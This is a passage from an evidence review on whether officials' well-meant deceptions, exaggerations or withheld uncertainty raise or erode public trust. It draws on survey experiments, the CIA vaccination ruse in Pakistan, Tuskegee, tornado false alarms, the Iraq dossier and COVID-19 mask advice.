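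The loss of acceptance also depends on what the agency would otherwise have said. According to the summary by Stedtnitz and colleagues, vague reassurance, such as calling a vaccine's side effects "acceptable", reduced people's willingness to take it almost as much as saying that it was less safe or effective than a flu vaccine. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having a worse vaccine. Vagueness would hardly help an agency with such a vaccine, so it could avoid the loss only by telling a specific falsehood.

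Alarming messages had a clearer short-term benefit. In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about the models researchers used to forecast the spread of COVID-19. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) reports that messages stressing the most frightening projections increased support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent, mainly among people who knew less about science.

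Reports of the same research differ on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* describes a loss of trust in the science, but quotes Kreps as saying that leaders can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in it. The review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) takes a middle position, that playing down uncertainty may help at first but do harm when the information changes.

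Kreps and Kriner also warned of a backlash if alarming forecasts fail. One of their surveys examined reversals directly, and people reacted badly to news that an outcome was worse than earlier estimates. But as Stedtnitz and colleagues note, each participant answered at only one point in time, so nobody was first persuaded by an alarming forecast and then asked again after it had failed. The surveys therefore measured the gain from alarm, but the later loss is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

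They also found that the source of criticism mattered. Criticism from Republican politicians, which people apparently expected, did not change confidence in the models. But support for using the models fell by 13 per cent when participants read a disparaging quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York. An accusation of deception may likewise do more damage when it comes from a campaign's own allies, since listeners can't attribute it to the usual hostility.

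### The argument that lying preserves trust

If frankness can reduce public support and alarm can increase it, an official might conclude that the public rewards dishonesty. Hyde (2025) makes a version of this argument in *Lying increases trust in science*. Trust in science requires openness, Hyde argues, yet openness often reduces trust because the effect depends on what people learn. Good news about science raises trust and bad news lowers it, so an institution could keep trust highest by always reporting good news, and would have to lie when there was none.

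Hyde's paper is a philosophical argument that draws on other people's evidence, although its title sounds like an experimental result and Bangor University presents it as a finding in *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*. One of Hyde's examples is the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a 2010 US law that requires drug and device manufacturers to report their payments to doctors. Hyde writes that trust in doctors fell once these links became public, and attributes the fall to patients' belief that good doctors have no such links.

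In *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science*, Hyde (2025) calls the noble lie "a fake solution" that most people consider wrong and that works only while nobody finds out. In Hyde's view, the underlying problem is that people expect scientists to be infallible and unbiased, so they lose trust even in scientists who deserve it.

The evidence partly supports the argument before a deception is exposed. Frightening forecasts increased support for models, and flattering official figures raised support for the government in Xiang and Neo's Chinese experiment. Students in Barnes and colleagues' study were less inclined to believe a scientist with a paid link to a company, even without signs of dishonesty. But false certainty brought no benefit in Batteux and colleagues' experiment, and in Petersen and colleagues' experiment, bad news about vaccines raised trust.

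The type of bad news may explain the difference. An agency that volunteers its vaccine's side effects makes the vaccine look worse but itself more honest, whereas a scientist who discloses a payment from industry gives people a reason to doubt the scientist. Hyde's argument is therefore stronger for institutions with embarrassing facts about themselves to hide than for those with unwelcome facts about the world.

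After exposure, trust in the confident representative ended up 0.34 standard deviations below trust in the cautious one. Eisend and colleagues found a similar pattern in advertising, where disclosure seriously harmed credibility only when it came late. The main exception is Xiang and Neo's experiment, in which the government kept more than half of its extra support after a correction, though people believed official statistics less.

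Batteux and colleagues' figures also allow a rough calculation of when false certainty would raise trust on average. Their best estimate is that it gained no trust at the start, in which case any chance of contradiction would make the average effect negative. If it instead gained 0.2 standard deviations, about the most that the data allow, and lowered trust by 0.34 when the contradiction came, the speaker would gain trust on average only if the chance of contradiction were below 37 per cent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.34)). The chance is often higher than that for a forecast that everybody can check within months, but it may be much lower for a secret that only a few people know.

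Hyde's preferred remedy is to teach people how science works. The forewarning in Gretton and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale version of this, and it stopped reversals from doing harm. It also made authorities who never changed their advice look less expert, as one would expect if people had been giving them too much credit. In Stedtnitz and colleagues' experiment, however, explaining the reasons for uncertainty added little to giving a range. Both tests lasted only a few minutes, far less time than a science education would take.

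### Accusations that officials hid the truth

Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that trust begins to erode as soon as people suspect officials of withholding information for the public's own good. Some survey evidence fits this. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing, and about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand.

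If those answers are accurate, distrust spread from one vaccine to all the others. But people are not very good at identifying the causes of their own attitudes, and someone who already disliked vaccines might well blame the government when surveyed. The survey also covered only hesitant people, so it has no data on those who noticed the same gaps and got vaccinated anyway.

A recent experiment tested the effect of an explicit accusation that health authorities had ignored evidence. In November 2025 the CDC, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* describes the revised page as legitimising a discredited link. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reports an experiment on the two versions with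 2,989 Americans. One group read the old page, which said that vaccines do not cause autism. Another read the new page, which said that studies had not ruled out a link and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting it. A control group read neither. Those who read the new page judged vaccines to be riskier.

The page's accusation that officials disregarded evidence is closer to exposed deception than a reminder of changed advice is. But the page also made a claim about the danger itself, and people who come to think a vaccine might cause autism will judge it riskier whatever they think of officials. The accusation was misleading, so any harm it did to the authorities' reputation was undeserved. It also attributed no kind motive to officials, and readers who assumed they had wanted to prevent needless fear might have reacted differently from those who suspected them of protecting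 drug companies.

To separate these reactions, researchers would need to show all participants the same reversal and vary only the reason given for it, such as new evidence, a lie to protect the public or a lie to protect the agency. Gretton, Rafkin, Batteux, Stedtnitz and their colleagues did not tell participants that officials had lied for their benefit. Lupoli did vary what readers learned about the motive in the story about the official who denied a security threat, but those readers had never relied on the official's word.

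## Changes in behaviour after real deceptions and false alarms

What people did after a real scandal is better evidence of how seriously they took it than what they say in surveys. Parents who turn away a vaccinator put their own child at risk, while survey participants lose nothing by saying that they no longer trust a health agency. But scandals are not randomly assigned, and vaccination rates rise and fall for many other reasons.

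### How difference-in-differences works

Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group strongly affected by an event and subtract the change over the same period in a less affected group. In an invented example, a newspaper reveals that a health agency lied. Most parents in one district read the story, and few in another do.

| Share of children vaccinated | Before the story | After the story | Change |
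|---|---|---|---|
| District where most parents read it | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| District where few parents read it | 60% | 56% | −4 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −8 points |

Vaccination fell by 12 points in the first district after the story, but it also fell by 4 points where few parents had read it, perhaps because clinics had closed. The estimated effect of the story is therefore 8 points. A before-and-after comparison of the first district alone would overstate the effect as 12 points. Comparing the two districts only after the story would be more misleading, because the first district still had the higher vaccination rate.

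The estimate is right only if both districts would have changed by the same amount without the story. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two districts moved in parallel in earlier years. The method also misses any effect of the story that both districts share. If the story caused 3 of the 4 points lost in the second district, the true loss in the first was 11 points, but the estimate would still be 8.

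### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In 2010 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children there as proof, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who began vaccinating children in the city against hepatitis B in March 2011 without telling the health authorities. The health workers he hired did not know the real purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July the Guardian revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban, an armed Islamist movement, then stepped up its propaganda against vaccines, accusing health workers of spying for the CIA and calling polio vaccination a plot to sterilise Muslims.

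Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured how vaccination changed afterwards. They used government household survey data on 18,795 children up to two years old, born between January 2010 and July 2012. Parents' memories of vaccinations are unreliable, so the researchers counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the entry on a vaccination card.

The researchers first compared children born at different times. Most children who get the polio vaccine have their first dose by three months, so parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly made their decision before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 had not. The main estimates leave out children born in between. Children get the measles vaccine at about nine months, so the unaffected group for measles was born before July 2010.

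The second comparison was between districts. The researchers had no direct record of which parents had heard the Taliban's messages, so they used each district's 2008 vote share for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won 3 per cent of the national vote but more than 20 per cent in some districts. The table shows how much further vaccination fell for each standard deviation increase in the coalition's vote share.

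| First dose of vaccine | Average rate | Extra fall, in percentage points | Extra fall, as a share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 | 19% |

The working paper's abstract reports a fall in vaccination rates of 12 to 20 per cent per standard deviation of Islamist support. The abstract of the journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), reports the same effect as a fall of 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to those at the 10th. The ratio between the ranges implies that these districts are about two standard deviations apart. For polio, the fall was about 11 percentage points larger at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. Neither range estimates the fall in Pakistan as a whole.

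The result held up under most of the obvious checks. Among children born too early for the news to affect their vaccination, vaccination followed similar trends in districts with more and less Islamist support. The polio estimate stayed between 4.4 and 5.9 points when the researchers adjusted for mothers' education, access to health care, armed conflict and local economic activity, which they estimated from satellite images of lights at night.

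Official records show that the number and size of polio vaccination drives did not change more in districts with strong Islamist support than elsewhere, which is evidence against the explanation that vaccinators stayed away from hostile districts. The children in the sample were also all born by July 2012, when militants began killing vaccinators, and the survey did not cover the tribal areas where the violence was worst.

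The study's reliance on vaccination cards is a weaker point. Only 3.6 per cent of parents said that they had not vaccinated their child against polio, and the share was even lower in the survey after the disclosure, so parents' own answers show no fall in vaccination. The researchers argue that parents overstate vaccination, and that families in Islamist districts did not become less likely to have a card, which makes a change in record-keeping an unlikely explanation. Other behaviour changed too. For each standard deviation of Islamist support, parents with a sick child became 6 percentage points less likely to consult a hospital, clinic or official health worker. The share of births with a traditional birth attendant rose by 3.8 points.

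Polio cases also rose by about 0.8 per district per year for each standard deviation of support, nearly doubling the average. This estimate is rougher because the researchers had only annual case counts and had to treat all of 2011 as coming after the disclosure.

The ruse involved the hepatitis B vaccine, but families refused polio, measles and diphtheria vaccines from a public programme that had no part in it. This spillover was on a much larger scale than the one Jamison and colleagues found among their deceived students. Parents had little way to tell an honest vaccinator from a spy, since both came to the door with the same equipment.

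Vaccination began to recover among children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators started working with local religious leaders and carrying printed and video copies of religious rulings in favour of vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this helped, though they did not test it. New parents regained some trust within a year or two, but children born around the time of the disclosure mostly did not catch up on missed vaccines as they grew older.

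### The news and the propaganda that used it

The disclosure and the propaganda came too close together for the study to separate their effects fully. To help tell them apart, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a 2013 survey of where 7,648 Pakistanis got their news. Vaccination fell most where people did not use or trust mainstream television and newspapers, which had covered the ruse well. This suggests that the news alone did not put parents off. The fall was also larger where more people supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders.

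Polio vaccination fell more among girls than boys, by 7.3 percentage points compared with 4.5 for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support. Some of the Taliban's rumours claimed that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls, which gave parents a reason to treat their daughters differently. The news of the ruse alone gave them no such reason.

This evidence suggests that the propaganda did much of the damage, but the survey of news habits took place two years after the disclosure, and the disclosure itself may have changed where people got their news. Mainstream outlets also generally defended vaccines, so their audiences heard a rebuttal along with the news. The comparison therefore doesn't show what effect the news would have had on its own.

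The propaganda's effect probably also depended on the news. Islamist leaders had called vaccination a conspiracy for years, but only after the disclosure could they point to a real doctor who had worked for the CIA. A Taliban edict of June 2012 named him. In 2020 conference slides, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated a "persuasion rate" of 31 to 42 per cent. This is roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those the message reached who did not already agree with it. An earlier review of research on persuasion found rates between 0.7 and 29.7 per cent. The estimate depends on assumptions about who heard what, but a true story at the centre of the rumours would help explain why they were so persuasive.

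In districts with little Islamist support, vaccination rates stayed stable after the disclosure, according to the researchers' summary for the University of Warwick. Exposure may therefore have had little effect on vaccination where no hostile group exploited it. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and an upward trend in vaccination could have hidden a loss. Difference-in-differences can't show whether it did, because the method removes any change common to all districts.

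The CIA used the ruse to find a terrorist leader, not to improve the children's health, even if the vaccines were genuine. The case shows how badly a deception can damage a trusted service that it uses as cover, but it is much weaker evidence of how people respond to a well-meant lie. An agency that had exaggerated the danger of measles to get children vaccinated could at least say that it had wanted them to be healthy.

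### The disclosure of the Tuskegee study

In a far crueller deception at Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service followed black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 to see how the disease developed without treatment. As *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) recounts, doctors told the 399 infected men that they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin when it became available. By the time press reports forced an end to the study, 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, 40 wives had caught it, and 19 children had been born with it.

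Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tested whether the disclosure led other black men to avoid doctors. They expected the news to matter most to people who resembled the victims and lived near them, so they compared black men aged 45 to 74 with white men of the same age, before and after 1972, and checked whether the gap between the two groups changed more near Tuskegee than far away. They repeated this with black women in place of white men. Comparing by group, period and distance together removes the effect of anything that affected all black men across the country or everyone near Tuskegee.

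For each standard deviation of closeness to Tuskegee, older black men had 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to black women. That is a fall of 20 to 30 per cent from their average before the disclosure. Their death rate rose by roughly 4 per cent relative to white men and 7 per cent relative to black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure took up to 1.4 years off black men's life expectancy at age 45, about 35 per cent of the 1980 gap with white men.

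The pattern did not appear when they compared white men with white women, or black women with white women. When they measured distance from other places in the United States instead, the effects were smaller than those for Tuskegee in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. In a 1998 national survey, black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee also expressed more distrust of doctors, but a survey taken that late cannot show that their distrust began in 1972.

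Others dispute the result. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), the economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the data and concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker had relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that their article offers no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised black men's mortality. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* accepts the statistics but questions the interpretation, and quotes the historian Susan Reverby, who also had doubts about attributing so much to one event. Alsan and Wanamaker replied that they did not put all the blame on one event, and pointed out that their estimate leaves about two-thirds of the gap unexplained.

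That reply does not fully answer the objection, because a third of the gap is still a lot to attribute to one news story. Men who lived closer to Tuskegee also tended to live in or near the Deep South, where older black men had many other reasons to die early. But Alsan and Wanamaker found similar results when they looked only at the South and when they allowed for unemployment and imprisonment, so the objection is not decisive. The fall in visits to doctors is more useful evidence than the rise in deaths because it is a more direct consequence of distrust, but it comes from the same contested design. The estimate of 1.4 years remains in dispute.

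Researchers have looked for traces of the effect half a century later, in COVID-19 vaccination. The University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* reports that the vaccination gap between black and white Americans narrowed more slowly closer to Tuskegee. The researchers found no such pattern around Tulsa, where a white mob massacred black residents in 1921. If Tuskegee is the cause, the effect has lasted far longer than the one in Pakistan, although a geographic pattern so many years later could have other explanations.

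Even at face value, these figures are an upper-end estimate of the damage a well-meant lie would do. Doctors deceived the men for forty years and let them die of a disease they could have treated. A black man who avoided hospitals after 1972 had learned both that government doctors had lied and that they might be willing to harm someone like him. People who discover a well-meant lie have much less reason to fear for their safety. An exposed exaggeration about a vaccine would probably do less damage than Tuskegee did.

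### Warnings that were sincere and wrong

Tornado warnings offer a comparison without deception, since forecasters issue them in good faith. In the United States, around three in four were false alarms in the years before 2015. People could conclude that forecasters are "crying wolf" and stop taking shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in casualty records from 1986 to 2004. They compared parts of the country where different shares of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. Places with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, so loss of trust may not explain all of this association.

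Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents had little idea of the rate and generally overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. In earlier survey research, the actual rate did predict behaviour, even though people could not perceive it accurately.

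Experiments can rule out differences between counties. PreventionWeb describes one at the University of Washington in which Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they also found that people trusted warnings more and were more likely to follow them when the warnings included a probability. Batteux and colleagues similarly found that a government representative who had given a range kept more trust when the forecast failed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism about both the warning and its source.

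Giving a probability with a warning probably helps because it tells people in advance how often to expect a false alarm. Suppose a tornado warning is right one time in four. Taking shelter is still worthwhile if being caught in the open would be more than four times as bad as the nuisance of going down to the basement, which it obviously is. Someone who understands this can sit through three false alarms without thinking less of the forecaster. But she would have good reason to object if he had privately put the chance at one in forty and called it one in four to make everyone take cover, because she would no longer know what any of his numbers meant.

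The tornado and Pakistan figures are not directly comparable. The tornado figure is a 12 to 29 per cent rise in deaths for each standard deviation of false alarms, while the Pakistan figure is a 12 to 20 per cent fall in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The difference between them would not show how much the intent to deceive adds to the damage of being wrong. If the casualty estimates are right, however, even honest mistakes can lead to deaths, so sincerity is not full protection. Similarly, Maxey's respondents punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for lies.

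False alarms also differ from a single exposed deception in that they accumulate slowly. A resident may live through a dozen over ten years, with some accurate warnings in between, and learn only a little about the forecasters' accuracy from each. In Pakistan, parents learned about the whole deception from one day's news, and someone was ready to interpret it for them.

### Dangers that officials hid to prevent panic

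The accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011 is a closer match to well-meant deception than the earlier cases, none of which was meant to help the people it fooled. The government had computer forecasts of where the wind would carry radioactive material, but it did not publish them until almost two weeks after the earthquake that caused the accident. Meanwhile, some residents of the nearby town of Namie fled to a district in the path of the fallout. An adviser to the prime minister later said that the government had feared causing panic. Officials also argued that the forecasts were unreliable because nobody knew how much radiation was escaping, so the government may have withheld them partly out of caution.

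The accident makes it very hard to measure what the secrecy itself did to trust. People who learned about the forecasts had also just seen the meltdown of reactors that the authorities had called safe, and more than 100,000 had left their homes. Any of this could have turned them against the government. A difference-in-differences study would need two groups that were equally harmed by the accident but differently affected by the secrecy. Comparing the people of Namie with evacuees from neighbouring towns would not meet this condition, because those who fled into the fallout had more reason to fear for their health as well as more reason to feel deceived.

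When officials hide a danger and nothing happens, few people ask afterwards what the government knew. Concealment usually comes to light because the danger turned out to be real, as it did with BSE in Britain. The known cases are therefore mostly ones in which the deception failed to protect people, and the public's anger is partly about the harm. Officials would probably lose less trust than these cases suggest if the public discovered a concealment that had hurt nobody.

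## Polls after the Iraq weapons claims, the pandemic mask advice and the leaked climate emails

Most experiments on exposed deception measure trust within minutes, but pollsters can ask about a real scandal for decades. The three cases here differ in how much anyone deceived the public. British officials exaggerated their intelligence about Iraq, probably knowingly. American health officials may have misled people about masks. Inquiries cleared the climate scientists whose emails leaked in 2009, but many people who followed the story believed the accusations anyway.

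### How the British dossier overstated the intelligence

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was producing more. British and American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. In *Report X Marks the Spot*, Herring and Robinson (2014) compared the dossier and its drafts with the intelligence behind them. They looked for outright lies, omissions that made the case more persuasive, and distortion (deliberately misleading framing).

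They found that in March 2002, when the draft still covered four countries, John Scarlett suggested dropping every country except Iraq, partly because this would hide the fact that Iraq's weapons were "not that exceptional". Scarlett chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the prime minister. The government dropped the other three countries.

The distortion came in September. On the 11th, the intelligence service MI6 received what Herring and Robinson call Report X, from a new source it was still assessing. The report claimed that Iraq had stepped up production of chemical and biological agents, but it seems to have offered little evidence beyond a promise of more to come. The next day, the head of MI6 told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the source was unproven. The table shows how the claim about production changed.

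| Date in 2002 | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Committee's assessment | Intelligence "indicates" that production is taking place |
| 10–11 September | Draft dossier | Iraq has weapons, some "probably" from recent production |
| 16 September | Draft dossier | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that production has continued |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword | Intelligence has established it "beyond doubt" |
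| 28 October | Committee's assessment | Intelligence "indicates" production |

The committee's own assessment was therefore no firmer in October than before Report X arrived. The promised evidence never came, and officials rejected the source in July 2003.

The government's own analysts at the Defence Intelligence Staff objected to the prominence of a claim that Iraq could fire such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. A senior colleague overruled them, citing Report X, new intelligence that was too sensitive for them to see.

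### What Blair and Bush believed

Both leaders had reasons to think the weapons existed. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and it seemed to be hiding things from United Nations inspectors. Most Western intelligence agencies made the same mistake. Former president George W. Bush later said "no one was more shocked and angry" when the weapons were not found, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs* (2023).

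British inquiries mostly treated the false weapons claims as an intelligence failure. Lord Butler's inquiry of July 2004, the most critical of the early ones, found that the dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. But it also found, The Conversation notes, that the false claims came from intelligence and were not simply made up. The much longer Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified" (quoted in Gaskarth, 2020, *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust*). It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. The report did not say that Blair lied, and The Independent reported his response that it showed "there were no lies".

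A leader can sincerely believe in a danger and still deceive people about the evidence for it. Butler said in 2007 that Blair had sincerely believed in the weapons but had been "disingenuous" about how conclusive the intelligence was. Herring and Robinson similarly argue that the officials who prepared the dossier knew its claims went further than the intelligence and "gambled that deception would become vindication". They are less sure that Blair's phrase "beyond doubt" was deceptive, because he may have convinced himself that Report X would lead to the missing evidence.

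On this reading, the dossier resembles a noble lie, in which people exaggerate the evidence for a danger they think is real. But the motive is open to dispute. Herring and Robinson trace the dossier to the government's need to win support for an American plan to remove the Iraqi dictator Saddam Hussein. People who suspect this have little reason to think the exaggeration was well meant.

### What voters concluded about Iraq

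In June 2003, three months after the invasion, the polling company Populus asked 1,003 British adults about the missing weapons, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the results. Thirty-four per cent said the controversy made them less likely to trust Blair on other issues, and 58 per cent thought the British and American governments had consciously exaggerated the evidence. But 58 per cent also thought military action was justified, so at least 16 per cent held both views.

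At least 24 per cent believed the weapons claims had been exaggerated but did not say they would trust Blair less on other issues. Some of them may have forgiven him because they agreed with the war, while others may already have lacked trust in him, and the poll cannot distinguish the two groups.

A July 2003 poll reported in Ipsos' *Trust In Blair And The BBC* found that 41 per cent of British adults considered Blair trustworthy and 49 per cent did not. The BBC, which was in a public dispute with the government over the dossier, scored 59 per cent. Disapproval of Blair's handling of Iraq exceeded approval by 23 percentage points, a much wider gap than during the fighting in the spring but close to the 24 points recorded just before the war. The size of the decline therefore depends on the starting point, because Blair had gained popularity during the war and then lost it.

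The Daily Star's *Poll finds Blair dishonest over Iraqi weapons* (2004) describes a poll published ten days after the Butler report concluded that Blair had not purposely misled the country. In it, 59 per cent of voters said he had been dishonest about the weapons, and 61 per cent said they did not trust him. Most voters evidently did not accept the finding of honest error, but without a poll from just before the report, nobody can tell whether it changed any minds.

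The Bush administration never directly accused Saddam Hussein of helping to plan the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it encouraged that belief by repeatedly linking his government to al-Qaeda. Pew Research Center found in October 2002 that 66 per cent of Americans thought he had helped the attackers. It is unclear how much the administration's hints contributed to this belief, since Americans were already inclined to think the worst of him.

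After the invasion, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether the administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons. The table compares their answers with the share who thought sending troops had been a mistake, using figures from Gallup's *Iraq Attitudes Show Little Change Immediately After Libby Indictments*. Gallup did not always ask both questions in the same poll, so some of the dates are a few weeks apart.

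| | Deliberately misled the public | Mistake to send troops |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2003 | 31% | 23% |
| July 2003 | 39% | 27% |
| Early 2004 | 43% | 42% |
| July 2004 | 45% | 50% |
| October 2004 | 47% | 46% |
| Late October 2005 | 53% | 54% |

Within weeks of the invasion, almost a third of Americans believed that the Bush administration had misled them. No one could yet be sure that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so these people probably distrusted Bush already.

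The timing suggests that turning against the war was not the only reason people called Bush dishonest. Suspicion of deceit had grown by eight points by July 2003, when few people yet thought the war a mistake. Over the next six months, the share who thought it a mistake rose by 15 points, while suspicion of deceit rose by only four. Americans seem to have judged Bush's honesty partly on the missing weapons, and the war on how it was going. By late 2005, new revelations made little difference. When prosecutors indicted Lewis Libby, a White House aide involved in a dispute with a critic of the weapons claims, 53 per cent felt misled, compared with 51 per cent in July.

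Pollsters could also get very different answers by changing a few words. In Moore, in *Measures of Bush's Credibility on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Gallup analyst compared polls from July 2003:

| What respondents could say about the administration | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It was "mostly lying" | 11% |
| It presented evidence it knew was false | 16% |
| It "deliberately misled" the public | 39% |
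| It "intentionally exaggerated" its evidence | 50% |
| It at least stretched the truth | 63% |

Most Americans thus suspected spin or exaggeration, but few suspected outright lies. Herring and Robinson reached a similar conclusion about the British dossier. The poll results could equally support a headline that most Americans thought Bush dishonest or one that few did.

### The mask advice

On 8 March 2020 Fauci told the television programme *60 Minutes*, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." He also said that health workers needed the limited supply. Less than four weeks later the CDC recommended that everyone cover their face in public, because people without symptoms could spread the virus, and Fauci became a prominent supporter of masks.

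Sandman (2022), who has advised companies, governments and activists on how to talk about risk, calls the March advice a lie in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies*. Sandman writes that Fauci gave the advice to save masks for health workers, not because he thought it was true, and that he later acknowledged this. People were suspicious of the advice and asked why nurses needed masks if masks did not work. Reason's *A New York Times Reporter Claims Americans Distrust the Government's COVID-19 Advice* adds that experts had recognised the danger of spread without symptoms for months before the CDC gave it as the reason for changing its advice.

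An expert who relied on the trials available in March 2020 could honestly have told people not to bother with masks. According to Quillette's *Masking Uncertainty in Public Health*, researchers ran ten randomised trials of masks in the community between 1946 and 2019. A review published in a CDC journal in February 2020 found no evidence that surgical masks reduced confirmed cases of flu.

But the trials were mainly about flu, and they had not tested the closer-fitting N95 masks. Their results could not justify a flat statement that masks failed against a new virus, such as the surgeon general's tweet that they "are NOT effective". The Quillette article points out that none of the leading officials explained the trials or their limits to the public. It accuses the CDC of hiding its uncertainty both when it dismissed masks and when it recommended them.

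The record fits Fauci withholding his uncertainty about masks better than it fits Sandman's account of a plain lie, which would require Fauci to have privately believed that masks worked. The shortage could have influenced him even if he didn't believe that. An official who thinks masks probably don't help, and who knows that hospitals are running out, has good reason not to mention that he might be wrong.

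People also disagree about which advice was deceptive. Those who think masks work may feel misled by the March advice, and those who don't may feel misled by the April advice. The Quillette article leans towards the second view. A poll question about trust in health officials would group all these critics together, although they wanted opposite things.

### The herd-immunity estimate

Fauci explained his statements about herd immunity at the time, which he had not done for the mask advice. He told the New York Times, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, that he was raising his estimate partly because of new science and partly on a gut feeling that the country was ready to hear what he really thought.

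Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and David Morens, an adviser to Fauci, agreed that the herd immunity threshold could be 85 per cent or more, though Lipsitch called this a "guesstimate". Few people could have objected if Fauci had cited only the science, but he said that polls on vaccination had also influenced him.

Fauci could also have said that the figure was uncertain. The CDC gave no figure and said on its website that "experts do not know". Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's head of immunisation, thought the old range was too low but also declined to give a new one. KTVU reported that days later Fauci denied that polls had guided him, called his earlier figures guesses and gave 75 to 80 per cent as a reasonable estimate. That range was narrower than the 70 to 90 per cent he had just described to the newspaper as the real one.

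### Trust in American health agencies

Sandman says the mask advice significantly reduced public trust in health officials, but he gives no figures. He admits that before the pandemic he had little evidence for his long-held view that well-meant dishonesty erodes trust, while his public health clients could point to lives that such dishonesty had saved.

In spring 2021 Harvard's school of public health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, asked Americans how much they trusted the recommendations of various authorities. Reason reports the share who had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in each.

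| Authority | Share with high trust |
|---|---|
| CDC | 52% |
| Local health departments | 44% |
| State health departments | 41% |
| Surgeon general | 40% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 37% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 33% |

These figures are low for a pandemic, but they come from a single point in time, so they do not show a fall in trust. The ranking also does not match the roles played in the mask reversal. The CDC, which issued the new advice, ranked highest, well ahead of the FDA, which regulates medicines and vaccines. If the reversal had been the main cause of distrust, the CDC might have been expected to rank lowest, unless trust in it had started much higher.

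By then Americans had other reasons to doubt health officials. California's health secretary, for example, had admitted that the state banned outdoor dining to keep people at home, not because evidence showed it was a significant risk. Another reason came in January 2024, when Fauci told a congressional committee that he had promoted the specific advice on masking children and staying six feet apart without first reviewing any scientific evidence for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fauci says no evidence for pandemic guidance on masking or social distancing*.

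Comparing 2020 with 2026 would be even harder, because the CDC has changed, for example by revising its page on vaccines and autism. An American who distrusts the agency in 2026 may be angry about its 2020 mask advice, or may have trusted it throughout the pandemic and stopped when it revised the page.

Asking people for their reasons helps a little. In the survey of vaccine-hesitant people described earlier, those who had become more sceptical because of official communication mostly blamed information that was confusing or seemed incomplete, but the survey was about vaccines, not masks. The experiments on changing health advice are better evidence that the mask reversal did some harm, because just reminding people of such changes made them trust scientists slightly less. These experiments cannot show how much of the harm came from suspicion that officials had lied.

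Sandman suggests that people can still trust health officials "the way a child can trust a parent", to want what is best for them but not to tell them everything. This is benevolence-based trust without integrity-based trust, the same combination that kind liars produced in Levine and Schweitzer's research. The 2021 survey measured only trust in recommendations, so it does not show whether Americans thought the officials meant well.

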